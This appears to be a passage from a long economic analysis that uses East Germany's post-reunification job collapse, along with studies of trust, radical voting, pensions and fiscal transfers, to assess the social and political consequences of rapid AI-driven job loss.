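Pension contributions were about €321 billion in 2025, according to the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, the federal office for social security. If AI cut total wages by 10 percent, the pension system would lose about €32 billion a year. The loss would be smaller in the first year, because unemployment insurance pays pension contributions for people who have just lost their jobs, but that insurance is also funded by contributions from wages. No such fall is visible yet, and pension contributions in the first seven months of 2026 were 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier.

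Western contributors covered the gap in East German pensions. After an AI shock, the money could come from inside the country, but the state would have to raise it from profits instead of wages. Suppose wages make up €60 of every €100 of national income, and AI shifts €6 of that to profits. At Germany's contribution rate of 18.6 percent, the pension system would lose €1.12. A modest levy of about 2.4 percent on the resulting €46 of profits would replace it, but profits are far easier to move abroad than wages, and the levy would have to grow if the shift continued.

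### Contributions compared with private savings

A country could also rely more on private savings, which would benefit from higher profits if people held shares. A broken career affects savings differently from pension points, because a point is worth the same whether someone earned it at 25 or at 60, while money saved at 25 has decades to grow. The table compares the fitter's career with the same career in reverse order, in which he has nineteen years of low pay, then six years without work, then twenty years at the average wage. In both cases he saves a fixed share of his wage when employed and nothing when unemployed, and the savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation.

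| Loss compared with 45 years at the average wage | Good years first | Bad years first |
|---|---|---|
| Pension points | −27% | −27% |
| Private savings | −23% | −36% |

Private savings would protect someone displaced in mid-career slightly better than a points-based pension does, but they would protect someone who struggled from the start much less well. East Germany's collapse hit people in mid-career, while the American payroll data suggest that AI is affecting beginners first. Under a pension system based on savings, an early setback would reduce retirement income unusually sharply.

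Higher returns could change this result. If the return rose to 5 percent from the moment the fitter lost his job, he would end up with 18 percent more than someone who had worked steadily with a 3 percent return, mostly because of what he had saved over the previous twenty years. But the younger worker would have little money invested when returns rose, and many displaced people would have to spend their savings on rent and food before they could benefit.

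German experience suggests that savings help when state pensions stagnate, but mainly for people who already have them. Western pensioners' real incomes grew after the early 1990s, and according to Kumpmann and his colleagues all of that growth came from sources other than the state pension. In 2001 Germany began to subsidise private pensions and slow the growth of state ones. Kumpmann and his colleagues cite research showing that low earners took up the subsidy less often and that it did not increase saving overall. Eastern pensioners had little besides the state pension and could not make up for its slower growth.

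## Loss of trust and support for radical parties

Most easterners' incomes rose after reunification, but this did little to make them loyal to the new political system. The Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), the renamed ruling party of the GDR, won about 11 percent of the eastern vote in the federal election of December 1990 and nearly 20 percent in October 1994. Many easterners now vote for the far-right AfD, founded in 2013.

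### What a layoff did to people's attitudes

In *Trust we lost*, Kellermann (2024) compared East Germans who had lost a job through a layoff or closure between July 1990 and December 1994 with East Germans who had not. About a fifth of the sample had been displaced in this way. The data come from the German survey that interviews the same people every year. The detailed results are in Kellermann's 2022 working paper of the same title.

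The survey did not ask who owned the firm, so Kellermann attributes every such layoff to the Treuhand or to the transition in general. That is a safe assumption for a steelworker but less so for a waitress. The table compares displaced workers' answers from 1995 onwards with those of other easterners of the same age, sex, education, marital status, earnings and current employment status.

| Effect of a layoff in 1990–94 | Percentage points |
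|---|---|
| Agrees that people can generally be trusted | −7.0 |
| Is interested in politics | −3.2 |
| Prefers a far-left or far-right party | +2.4 |
| Identifies with no party | +3.3 |

The effects on trust and on support for radical parties are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level by the more cautious of Kellermann's two measures of uncertainty. The other two effects narrowly miss that level.

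Kellermann describes effects lasting up to 30 years, but the results for individual years are less consistent. The survey measured trust four times, and the gap is clear in 2003 and 2008 but not in 2013 or 2018. The gaps in political interest and party attachment were small or absent in the mid-1990s and opened in the early 2000s. Support for radical parties, by contrast, was highest at the start and then faded. Many displaced people seem to have given up on politics about ten years after losing their jobs, once eastern wages had stopped catching up and young people were leaving again.

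People who distrust others may also be more likely to lose their jobs, which would produce the same gaps even if layoffs had no effect. Kellermann therefore compared the same people before and after they were laid off, in the years up to 1995. Their political interest fell slightly, and they became about 3 percentage points more likely to identify with no party. Their support for radical parties did not change. West Germans who lost jobs in the same years did not react in a comparable way.

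Kellermann thinks the layoffs did this damage because people could blame a public agency for them. As a check, Kellermann repeated the analysis for easterners who lost jobs between 2000 and 2004, when the Treuhand no longer existed, and found no significant effects. But the estimates for political interest (−3.4 points) and for having no party (+4.3 points) are about as large as the originals, only less precise. Later layoffs may therefore have put people off politics just as much, even though the Treuhand didn't cause them. The check supports Kellermann's explanation better for trust and for radical parties, where no similar effects appear.

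The effects on trust and political interest appeared mainly among people who still lived in the East. They were also larger among people from better-off households and among those who had been satisfied with the GDR's social security in June 1990. Kellermann concludes that people were reacting to economic loss, because better-off households had more to lose. But these households often had a second income, so lost status could explain the pattern equally well. Easterners who kept their own jobs in hard-hit counties were slightly less interested in politics and slightly less attached to parties, but no less trusting.

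### Why the PDS recovered

Hager, Hennicke and colleagues (2022), in *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash*, studied the 1,438 eastern municipalities that had at least one Treuhand firm. For each municipality, they calculated the share of these firms that the agency had sold, closed or returned to owners whom the Nazis or the GDR had expropriated. They compared how the PDS vote changed across the municipalities between the federal elections of 1990 and 1994. Comparing changes removes the influence of anything permanent about a place, such as an old socialist tradition.

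The PDS gained about 1.5 points more in municipalities where the agency sold every firm than in those where it returned every firm. Few municipalities were at either extreme, and the gap was 0.58 points for a more typical difference between them (one standard deviation). The effect had disappeared by the 1998 election.

The Treuhand sold 57 percent of its firms and closed 28 percent. At those rates, the estimates imply that the two together raised the PDS vote by about 1.2 points, out of a total rise of roughly 9. On this rough calculation, sales and closures explain about an eighth of the party's recovery.

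Even that eighth is uncertain. Municipalities with many sales had already voted differently from the others in two earlier elections in 1990, before the agency had sold much, and one of those differences was slightly larger than the effect. When Hager and colleagues adjust for more local characteristics, including productivity in 1987 and the Communist vote in 1933, the 1990 differences are no longer significant, but the 1994 result still holds.

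Hager and colleagues think that the sales helped the PDS because easterners considered them unfair. West German investors bought 51 percent of the firms, including most of the largest and most productive. If resentment of western buyers was the cause, sales to easterners should have had no effect. Easterners could buy firms mainly through management buyouts, in which existing staff took over. The agency sold roughly 3,000 firms this way, with almost no effect on the PDS vote. Returning firms to former owners, who had some tie to the place, did not help the party either.

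These results do not prove that resentment of westerners was the cause. Management buyouts mostly involved small firms, which would have attracted less attention whoever bought them. Closures helped the PDS almost as much as sales did, although closed firms had no new owner to resent. Hager and colleagues attribute this to the widespread belief that the Treuhand shut viable plants to protect western competitors.

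The best-known example is the potash mine at Bischofferode in Thuringia. The Treuhand merged it with a western rival based 30 kilometres away, and the rival closed it. The miners occupied the mine and went on hunger strike for 81 days. Nobody has established how profitable the mine was, but the miners' slogan, "Bischofferode is everywhere", fitted what many easterners already thought. In a 1994 survey, 65 percent of easterners said reunification had brought more advantages to the West than to the East, and 63 percent agreed that West Germans had conquered the GDR in colonial style.

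Other explanations did worse in the tests. Treuhand firms in an average municipality cut 62.5 percent of their jobs between 1990 and 1994, but the effect of sales on the PDS vote was no larger where the losses were above average. People who became unemployed for the first time were no more likely to say they would vote for the PDS. Corruption does not seem to have mattered either. The director of the Treuhand's Halle branch took more than 4.5 million deutsche marks in kickbacks, yet the effect of sales was no larger in that region. The effect also did not depend on how many voters had moved away.

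Kellermann's results for municipalities seem to contradict this. Where the Treuhand's firms had lost ten more jobs per hundred residents, far-left parties won about 1.6 points more in elections from 1994 to 2021, and the established parties about 1.2 points less. But Kellermann compared places, and those that depended on big state firms may always have been friendlier to the left. The two studies that followed the same people over time found that losing a job did not quickly push them towards the PDS. Layoffs seem to have made people withdraw from politics, while anger about how the firms changed hands won the party some votes.

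That anger could have helped the far right, but in the early 1990s the far-right parties were small in the East. The PDS had members and offices everywhere, and it was the only sizeable party that westerners did not run. It also attacked the Treuhand from the beginning.

### The AfD's late rise

In the 2021 federal election, Die Linke, the party into which the PDS had merged, won 10.4 percent of the eastern vote and the AfD won 20.5 percent. On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8 percent in the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, according to preliminary figures in *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). Turnout was 77.8 percent, up from 60.3 percent in 2021 and the highest in a state election there since reunification. Because turnout rose so much, the table also gives each party's support as a share of all eligible voters, ignoring spoiled ballots.

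| Saxony-Anhalt | Votes 2021 | Votes 2026 | Of all eligible, 2021 | Of all eligible, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 20.8% | 43.8% | 12.5% | 34.1% |
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 37.1% | 17.2% | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| Die Linke | 11.0% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 8.4% | 9.3% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Did not vote | | | 39.7% | 22.2% |

Die Linke kept its support among eligible voters, so on balance the AfD did not grow by taking its voters. The numbers of non-voters and CDU voters both fell sharply. The totals do not show how individuals changed their votes, but many people who stayed at home in 2021 must have voted for the AfD in 2026.

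Two weeks later the AfD also came first in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, where the CDU missed the 5 percent threshold and dropped out of a German state parliament for the first time. ntv's *AfD in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern vor SPD* (2026) reports the count. On 8 December Saxony-Anhalt's parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier with 44 of 83 votes. He is the first far-right politician to lead a German state government since the Second World War, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD has only 39 seats, so at least five members of other parties voted for him in the secret ballot.

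Current unemployment explains these results poorly, because unemployment in the East had already been falling for eight years when the AfD appeared in 2013. If job losses are responsible, they must be the old ones, and their effect must have been long delayed.

The direct effect of the job losses is far too small to explain much of the support for radical parties in the East. In Kellermann's data, a layoff in the early 1990s raised support for these parties by 2.4 percentage points, and about a fifth of easterners in the sample had been laid off. This adds about half a point to the parties' support across the East, and part of that went to the radical left. Hardly any voters under 50 lost a job in the collapse themselves, since someone who started work at 18 in 1990 turned 54 in 2026.

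Municipalities with more Treuhand job losses have voted slightly less for the far right. For every ten additional jobs lost per hundred residents, the far-right vote share was about 0.4 percentage points lower. The data end in 2021, before the AfD's largest victories. The estimate also probably misses indirect effects, because Kellermann compared municipalities in counties with similar unemployment, migration and average age, and a wave of layoffs can change all of these. For example, if layoffs drove young people away and the shrinking towns later turned to the AfD, this comparison would hide the connection.

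Emigration can raise the AfD's share of the vote just by changing who is left to vote. Suppose 35 percent of a district's 1,000 voters would support the AfD, but only 15 percent of the 125 who move west would. After they leave, the AfD has 331 of the remaining 875 voters, or 38 percent. This district loses one in eight voters, which is roughly the East's net loss to the West since 1989, so even a large difference in views between those who left and those who stayed would add only about 3 points. Any larger effect would have to come from how decline changed the views of the people who stayed.

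Layoffs may also have helped radical parties indirectly. They made people less attached to any party, and this effect grew in the 2000s, so a new party could later have found many voters with no party loyalty. The AfD's success among former non-voters in Saxony-Anhalt fits this idea, but Kellermann's data do not show whether the same people were laid off, lost their attachment to a party and then turned to the AfD.

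The memory of the Treuhand may matter more than the layoffs, because people can resent events they did not experience. Björn Höcke, a prominent AfD politician, has blamed the agency in speeches for the East's economic problems. His party says the West stole easterners' life's work. Die Linke also called the Treuhand years a trauma in 2019, but by then it had served in eastern state governments and could hardly present itself as an outsider.

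### Four other explanations

The main alternative to the job losses as an explanation for eastern distrust is life in the GDR. *The Long-Lasting Effects of Communism on Trust*, a master's dissertation by Varela dos Santos (2026), uses the same survey as Kellermann to compare people who lived in the two German states before 1989. Decades later, easterners scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on a trust index based on several questions. The gap was largest for people who had experienced the regime in early adolescence, and smaller for easterners who had moved west. People who had relatives or close friends in the West while Germany was divided trusted others more. Easterners born after 1989 also trusted less, mainly because of their mothers' influence.

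Kellermann's 7-point effect is about 0.15 standard deviations, though the questions differ. It applies to only a fifth of easterners, so layoffs would account for about 0.03 of the 0.3 gap, or a tenth. We cannot conclude that the regime accounts for the rest, because almost everyone who grew up in the GDR also lived through the collapse of its economy, and comparing easterners with westerners cannot separate the two. Kellermann avoids this problem by comparing easterners with each other, but that comparison cannot explain what they have in common.

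The economists Becker, Mergele and Woessmann argue that East and West are also hard to compare because the two regions already differed before the division, for example in the size of the working class, and because the people who fled west before the GDR built the Wall in 1961 were not typical of those who stayed. Varela dos Santos still found a similar gap in trust after adjusting for parents' education and leaving out people who had moved. Older differences may also explain why voters in the East were receptive to a socialist party in 1994. They explain support for the AfD poorly, because differences that go back to the 1930s cannot account for its vote doubling in five years.

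Immigration fits the timing better and probably explains the national rise of the AfD. The AfD began as a party opposed to rescue loans for indebted euro countries and grew quickly after it made immigration its main subject in 2015, when large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany. But far fewer immigrants have settled in the East than in the West, so something specific to the East, other than local immigrant numbers, explains why the same message wins so many more votes there.

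A separate eastern identity, based on the feeling that westerners look down on the East and make its decisions, may help explain support for the AfD there. The feeling is older than the party. Hager and colleagues report that a 1994 national survey asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that the fate of East Germans depended on their own effort. Easterners averaged 2.3 and westerners 3.1. Kellermann's test of whether people reacted to their neighbours' layoffs found only weak signs of solidarity, but it compared counties within the East, so it would not detect a grievance that all easterners share.

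The most plausible link between 1990 and the AfD is an eastern identity, together with distrust that the GDR had already created. The collapse contributed to that identity, mostly through the way westerners took over eastern firms and institutions and much less through people's own layoffs. This is a judgement based on several imperfect studies, none of which tests every step from the collapse to AfD support.

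### Higher incomes, fewer births, longer lives

If replacing lost income had been enough, other measures of well-being should also have improved, and some did. Deaths rose briefly around 1990, especially among men, but eastern life expectancy then climbed quickly. Within about twenty years, eastern women lived almost as long as western women, and the gap for men had shrunk by more than half. In Russia, where output also collapsed but no rich partner paid for pensions and hospitals, men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

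The number of births in the East fell by more than half between 1989 and 1992, even as pensions and wages rose fastest. Part of the fall came from women having children later. Women in the GDR had typically had their first child in their early twenties, and many now waited until they were older, as western women did. But the drop was too sudden to be only a change of habit. A young woman in 1992 did not know whether she would have a job in two years, and benefits could not remove that uncertainty.

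In Kellermann's data, people who had lost a job in the early 1990s had about a fifth lower odds of reporting a higher level of life satisfaction, even when they later had the same earnings and employment status as others. In 1995 and 1996, they were also 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to say that they controlled their own lives, that plans could succeed or that wishes could come true.

Support from West Germany did a great deal for East Germans' health and material living standards, but much less for their confidence in the future or their sense of control. A government that judged its response to mass job loss only by incomes or death rates would have concluded by the mid-1990s that the East was doing well.

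### Who would seem to gain from AI

If Hager and colleagues are right, resentment depends on who appears to profit as well as how much people lose. Most Treuhand firms made losses, so the profits of their western buyers were often only rumoured. A company that replaced its staff with AI and earned more would report the gain in its accounts. Companies already attribute some layoffs to AI, which gives workers something definite to blame.

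The counterpart of the western buyer could differ by country. In the United States, the obvious winners would be the shareholders of AI companies and of the firms that use their products, many of them Americans with retirement savings. In Germany or France, the most capable AI systems mostly come from American companies, so voters could easily see automation as a transfer of income abroad. That would be closer to the eastern complaint of 1994, though cheaper or better services could soften it.

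East Germans could also blame their own government, because a public agency had signed the papers. AI would reach most workplaces through thousands of private decisions, and Kellermann argues that job losses without a clear culprit produce less political anger. But the research on imports that Kellermann cites suggests that such losses still produce plenty of anger. Support for right-wing or nationalist causes grew in the parts of the United States, Britain and western Europe that Chinese competition or factory losses hurt most, although no public agency had dismissed the workers.

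Automation has had similar effects. The economists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries and found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that American districts with more new robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. These voters supported parties and candidates who offered a broader explanation for their trouble, even though its direct cause was robots rather than immigrants or foreign competitors.

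AI might not push voters in the same direction as robots did. Robots mainly replaced vocationally trained factory workers, among whom the radical right was already doing well. Office workers, programmers and graduates are more exposed to AI, and fewer of them vote for the radical right. In East Germany, the labour market collapse helped the far left in 1994, and the far right took up the same grievance two decades later, so the direction seems to depend heavily on which parties are available and what they offer.

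If the political effects of AI layoffs followed the same timing as in East Germany, an election held soon after the layoffs would also be a poor guide to the eventual damage. The PDS gained within four years, but the effect that Hager and colleagues measured was gone after eight, and the withdrawal from politics that Kellermann measured became clear only after about ten.

Young people might react most, since AI seems to be reducing their chances of a first job just as they vote for the first time. Research on other countries suggests that the effects of early political experiences last. Younger American voters punished Richard Nixon for Watergate more than older ones did, and a corruption scandal in Italy in the early 1990s left first-time voters with lower trust for decades. Almost all East Germans were new to free elections in 1990, and Kellermann suggests that this made their disappointment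 deeper. But Kellermann found no consistent differences between age groups, so the East German evidence gives no reason to expect job loss to reduce a 24-year-old's faith in politics more than a 50-year-old's.

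## Differences that affect the whole comparison

People looking for a precedent for mass job loss from AI often choose the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States. *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026) compares it with East Germany. Workers displaced by the China shock got little help, while those in East Germany got a great deal.

### Charles London's two cases

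London's blog post, which he wrote in a day, assumes that AI removes many jobs in less than ten years and that new jobs arrive much later, so many people stay out of work or earn less. He does not call this outcome likely. He argues that redistribution would prevent poverty and early deaths, but not political anger or a lost sense of purpose. A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) might therefore not be enough.

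For the China shock, London relies mostly on the work of David Autor and his co-authors. The share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell by a third between 1990 and 2007. The share of the population in work fell by about 0.8 percentage points more in places with high exposure to Chinese imports than in places with low exposure. Deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide rose by 2 to 3 per 100,000 people in the more exposed counties. Marriages and births declined there, and voters turned towards conservative Republicans.

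Incomes rose and death rates fell in East Germany, but London lists signs of distress. The fertility rate dropped by 40 percent between 1990 and 1991. Life satisfaction fell sharply after 1990, and even at its later peak in 1999 it was slightly below the level just before reunification.

The contrast in deaths is the best part of his argument. The fall in men's life expectancy in Russia, which had no rich partner, supports it. But East Germans got western hospitals as well as income support, and American overdose deaths also depended on the supply of opioids, so income support cannot explain the whole difference.

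The other signs of distress are weaker evidence. London presents the rise of the PDS from 11 to 20 percent as a response to privatisation, but privatisation accounts for only about an eighth of it, according to estimates by Hager and colleagues. Part of the fall in births came from women having children later. 1990 is an unusual starting point for measuring life satisfaction, because East Germans had just won the freedom to travel and vote, and most still had their jobs.

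The two cases also differ in the size of the shock, as well as in the help people received. East Germany lost over a third of its jobs, whereas the China shock reduced employment in exposed places by less than one percentage point relative to other places. London takes the similar symptoms in both cases as a sign that money did not help much. But because East Germany's shock was far larger, similar symptoms could mean that the money helped a lot.

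East Germans did not receive a basic income. They received pensions, unemployment benefits tied to their old wages, new roads and subsidised factories, while westerners took over many of their firms and offices. We therefore cannot tell from their experience how people would react to an unconditional payment.

### Is the China shock a better precedent?

The China shock resembles AI in a way that East Germany's collapse does not, because the American economy kept growing while factory workers lost their jobs. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* makes this comparison. Rogelberg's *‘The gains will be substantial’* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is following "the same playbook" and finds that reassuring. Overall American unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the value added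 of American manufacturing rose by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024.

Autor, who helped coin the term "China shock", says AI will not repeat it. He gave Gardels three reasons in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*. Chinese imports hit particular towns that made furniture, textiles or toys, while AI will affect work almost everywhere. Imports wiped out entire industries, while AI will change tasks within industries that survive. And imports forced American firms to cut their prices, while AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer inputs, so many firms will welcome it even if their workers suffer. Autor has also said he expects AI to disrupt work more slowly than Chinese imports did, but London thinks recent progress suggests otherwise.

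Autor's three reasons count even more strongly against a comparison with East Germany. The collapse there covered a whole region, most of its industries failed together, and it began with prices falling by nearly half. It is probably too pessimistic to expect AI to hollow out towns as monetary union did in Saxony. But jobs can disappear without ruining a town. Autor points out that the United States has lost millions of clerical jobs, yet nobody talks about a "clerical shock" because the jobs weren't concentrated in one place where people could see them disappear.

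Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* compares exposure to the two shocks. About 5 percent of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports grew by 15 percentage points or more relative to output. The share of workers highly exposed to AI is under 1 percent if that means AI can do at least 90 percent of an occupation's tasks, and 27 percent if it means at least half. In the ten local labour markets most exposed to the China shock, average exposure was 5.8 times that of a typical area, compared with 1.2 times for AI.

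The group also expects workers exposed to AI to cope better, because they are better educated and better paid. In the hardest-hit industries, low-paid workers lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

East Germany weakens the argument that education protects workers. Its workers had better formal qualifications than West Germans, but a third of the jobs still disappeared. Graduates had the lowest unemployment, so education strongly affected who got the remaining jobs, but it did not create enough of them. Education protects workers well when a shock hits 5 percent of them, but much less well when it hits 35 percent.

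East Germany's labour market collapse was fast and large, so the evidence on who found work again or gave up looking is useful if AI hits faster and harder than the Economic Innovation Group expects. The group accepts that this could happen, but it goes too far in saying that comparisons with the China shock or any other historical shock would then be pointless.

Its argument about interest rates is stronger. A central bank can do little for a few factory towns, but it can support spending when jobs disappear across a whole country. East Germany had no central bank of its own after July 1990. The United States has one, so fast AI automation would probably reduce demand less there than the collapse did in East Germany.

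### Who would pay

West Germany's first support package provided 115 billion deutsche marks over six years. By 2004 the transfers had passed €1.2 trillion and were running at about €80 billion a year, according to figures London cites. Enenkel and Rösel (2022), in *German Reunification*, put the total between 1990 and 2018 at more than £2 trillion in 2019 prices, or more than a quarter of what East Germany produced. In 2003, pensions, unemployment benefits and other social payments made up 45 percent of the transfers, grants to eastern state governments 21 percent, infrastructure 13 percent and business support 9 percent. These are gross figures, which do not subtract the taxes that easterners paid.

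The money raised incomes more than it raised production. Median disposable income in the East settled at about 85 percent of the western level. GDP per person was still 66 percent of the western level in 2023, according to Economics Observatory. *35 Jahre Wiedervereinigung* (Röhl 2025) gives 72 percent for the five eastern states without Berlin.

West Germany, which had roughly four times as many people as the East and much higher wages, could share the cost of supporting East Germans who lost their jobs. If AI displaced workers across a whole country, there would be no unaffected region to share the cost. Suppose 35 percent of a region's workers lose their jobs and receive 60 percent of the average wage. If the region's remaining workers pay for this alone, it takes 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.65, or 32 percent of their wages. If a region four times as large with no job losses shares the cost, and wages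 are the same everywhere, it takes 4.5 percent.

Unlike East Germany's shock, an AI shock could pay for itself because output would rise, but the gains may come too late. In the earlier example of a clerk who writes reports, AI replaces 48 minutes of work per report, worth €32 in wages. The firm switches as soon as AI costs slightly less than that, so it saves little at first.

| Year | Firm's saving per report | Saving as a share of lost wages |
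|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4.00 | 13% |
| 2 | €12.40 | 39% |
| 3 | €18.28 | 57% |
| 4 | €22.40 | 70% |

Even if the state took the firm's whole saving, it could not pay the clerk 60 percent of her lost wages before year 4. If competition forced the firm to cut its prices, customers would get the saving and the state would have to find the money elsewhere.

Taxes make the problem worse in Europe, as Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, show with a model of the 27 EU countries. European governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so when automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, tax revenue lags behind the economy. In simplified form, the loss of revenue as a share of the economy is

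(tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × fall in labour's share of income.

If labour were taxed at 40 percent and capital at 20 percent, a 5-point fall in labour's share of national income would reduce tax revenue by 1 percent of national income. In one economic study's main scenario, another 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks shift from labour to capital. Output grows by 12 percent, but the government deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point as a share of value added.

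That result assumes that health care, education and other public services grow with demand. If governments held them fixed in real terms, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. But even with services fixed, the deficit would rise if foreigners supplied all the extra capital, because income paid abroad isn't subject to consumption tax, and possibly not to capital tax either. Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone still has a job, so their estimates leave out unemployment benefits for displaced workers. They also assume that other transfers grow with the economy, so governments that tied benefits to prices or wages instead would save money.

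West German support also lasted for decades because all the main parties backed it and kept renewing it. Autor doubts that voters would accept permanent transfers to people without work, since the people paying would ask, "How do they get the right to our stuff?" German unity was one reason to support East Germans, but people who lost their jobs to software would need a different one. Officials would also struggle to tell whether someone had lost a job to AI or for ordinary reasons, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. In East Germany they hardly needed to make that distinction, since the normal benefit system covered everyone.

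The East German case therefore overstates how easily a government could protect incomes in the first years of fast AI automation. After that, the difficulty would depend on how large the gains from AI are and whether the state can tax them.

### A known destination

East Germany introduced West German institutions within weeks. Enenkel and Rösel write that policy had no overall strategy beyond imitating the West, and that officials used western averages as targets even for police numbers and school sizes. Workers did not know whether they would find a job, but they could see in the West which occupations existed and roughly what those jobs paid.

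Having the western economy as a model helped less than one might expect. About half of eastern workers were in industry, compared with a third in the West, so copying the western economy would have cut industry's share of jobs by a third. But industrial employment fell from 3.5 million in 1988 to 1.6 million in 1992, and to about 1 million by the early 2000s. Enenkel and Rösel also report that officials considered retraining risky because it was often unclear which skills would be needed.

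The West German economy that the East was trying to catch up with was also shifting towards services in large cities. Business subsidies in the East still went mainly to manufacturing in small towns, as they had in West Germany. *25 Jahre Deutsche Einheit* (2015), a debate published in *Wirtschaftsdienst*, counts the adoption of this western development path among the reasons for the remaining gap.

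With AI there is no such model to copy, even a flawed one. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how earlier technologies destroyed particular jobs but lowered costs and created new industries, so that total employment kept growing over the long run. It is unclear whether AI will do the same. Nobody can yet name any new occupations it might create, so a displaced accountant cannot train for them.

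East Germans had to get used to new laws, tax forms, landlords and political parties all at once, whereas someone who loses a job to AI stays in a familiar society. The comparison therefore exaggerates the general upheaval. But it also makes finding new work look easier than it would be, and that matters more here.

### One shock or several

East German workers lost jobs repeatedly in the 1990s, many for a second time when the building boom ended. But the original shock was over once firms had closed or adjusted to western prices. After that, nothing made the remaining workers less competitive every year. AI might keep making workers less competitive, because developers keep improving it.

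This matters because the steady unemployment rate depends on both the monthly job-loss rate, s, and the monthly job-finding rate, f, as in the earlier formula s / (s + f).

| | 20% of the unemployed find work each month | 10% find work each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of workers lose their jobs each month | 4.8% unemployed | 9.1% unemployed |
| 2% lose their jobs each month | 9.1% unemployed | 16.7% unemployed |

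If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 20 percent of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at 4.8 percent. If AI doubled the first rate and halved the second, unemployment would rise to 16.7 percent and stay there as long as the new rates lasted. If AI instead put an extra 10 percent of the labour force out of work in a single month and the old rates then returned, unemployment would jump to 14.8 percent but fall to about 5.4 percent within a year. The single shock would raise unemployment faster, but it would cause far less unemployment over a decade than a lasting change in the rates.

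The second row of the table is far from current conditions. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that layoffs and business closures end about 30 million American jobs in an ordinary year. That is about 1.6 percent of payroll jobs a month, although many of these workers go straight to another job. An extra 1 percent a month would mean 1.6 million more job losses every month, whereas Goldman estimated AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month.

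Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that some economists object to models that treat AI as a one-time shock like electricity or the steam engine. In *the messy middle*, Kinder gives an example of what repeated shocks could look like. A semiconductor engineer in their sixties had lost a well-paid career and was driving for Uber, a job now threatened by Waymo's driverless cars. AI had not taken the engineer's first job, so the story only illustrates the risk.

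Repeated shocks would also make it harder to justify learning a new trade. An eastern woman who retrained in 1993 needed about 52 months to come out ahead. If AI had a 5 percent chance each year of making an occupation obsolete, 80 percent of occupations would last that long, but only 38 percent would if the chance were 20 percent.

Unemployment in eastern Germany eventually fell, so the comparison would be misleadingly hopeful if AI kept displacing people. It would be fair if AI progress slowed, or if firms automated most of what they could in a single wave.

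### How fast it would happen

East Germans had less than eight months between the opening of the Wall and monetary union, whereas forecasts for AI differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

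Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that beats highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They answered in April and May 2026, before the models released that autumn, so some would probably give earlier dates now.

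Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and firms need time to use it, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in late 2024, before the AI agents of 2026, that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only about 5 percent of jobs within ten years. Andrea Nahles, who runs Germany's employment agency, said in November 2026 that AI could cost the country 800,000 jobs within 15 years, according to Rundschau Online's *Nahles warnt*. That is about 53,000 jobs a year, whereas East Germany alone lost more than a million a year. At the other extreme, Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" camp, popular with some technology executives and investors, which expects demand for labour to collapse across large parts of the economy within a few years.

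Faster job loss does more harm, even when the total number of lost jobs is the same. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) reports that automation since 1985 opened a wage gap of up to 50 percent between the most exposed American occupations and unaffected ones, but workers had decades to change occupations. In a simulation where AI reached the same scale by 2030, wages fell sharply and immediately, especially in office and other cognitive work.

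Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, shows how this could happen through crowded retraining systems. In the model, displaced workers need trainers, places on courses, certificates and advice, and the supply of these is limited. Each worker's chance of finding a way back is

r = r₀ × (1 − e^(−x)) / x,

where r₀ is the chance in an uncrowded system, and x is the number of people who would get through each year without crowding, divided by the number the system can handle. If the two are equal, so that x is 1, each person's chance falls to 63 percent of r₀. If three times as many people need help as the system can handle, it falls to 32 percent. Some of those waiting give up and leave the labour force for good.

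Levy Yeyati compares two paths to the same level of automation. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers permanently leave the labour force, compared with 26 percent on the fast path. AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2 percent for the faster path to be worthwhile, even after counting the value of free time to people who stop working.

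The paper's figures imply that AI eventually automates about 35 percent of labour tasks, which happens to match the share of jobs East Germany lost. They also imply that displacement on the fast path peaks at 8.7 percent of the workforce a year, whereas East Germany lost an average of almost 12 percent of its jobs a year for three years. By late 1992 about 834,000 easterners were in early retirement, equal to a quarter of the lost jobs. This is close to the model's 26 percent but does not confirm the model, because the government had paid older workers to leave.

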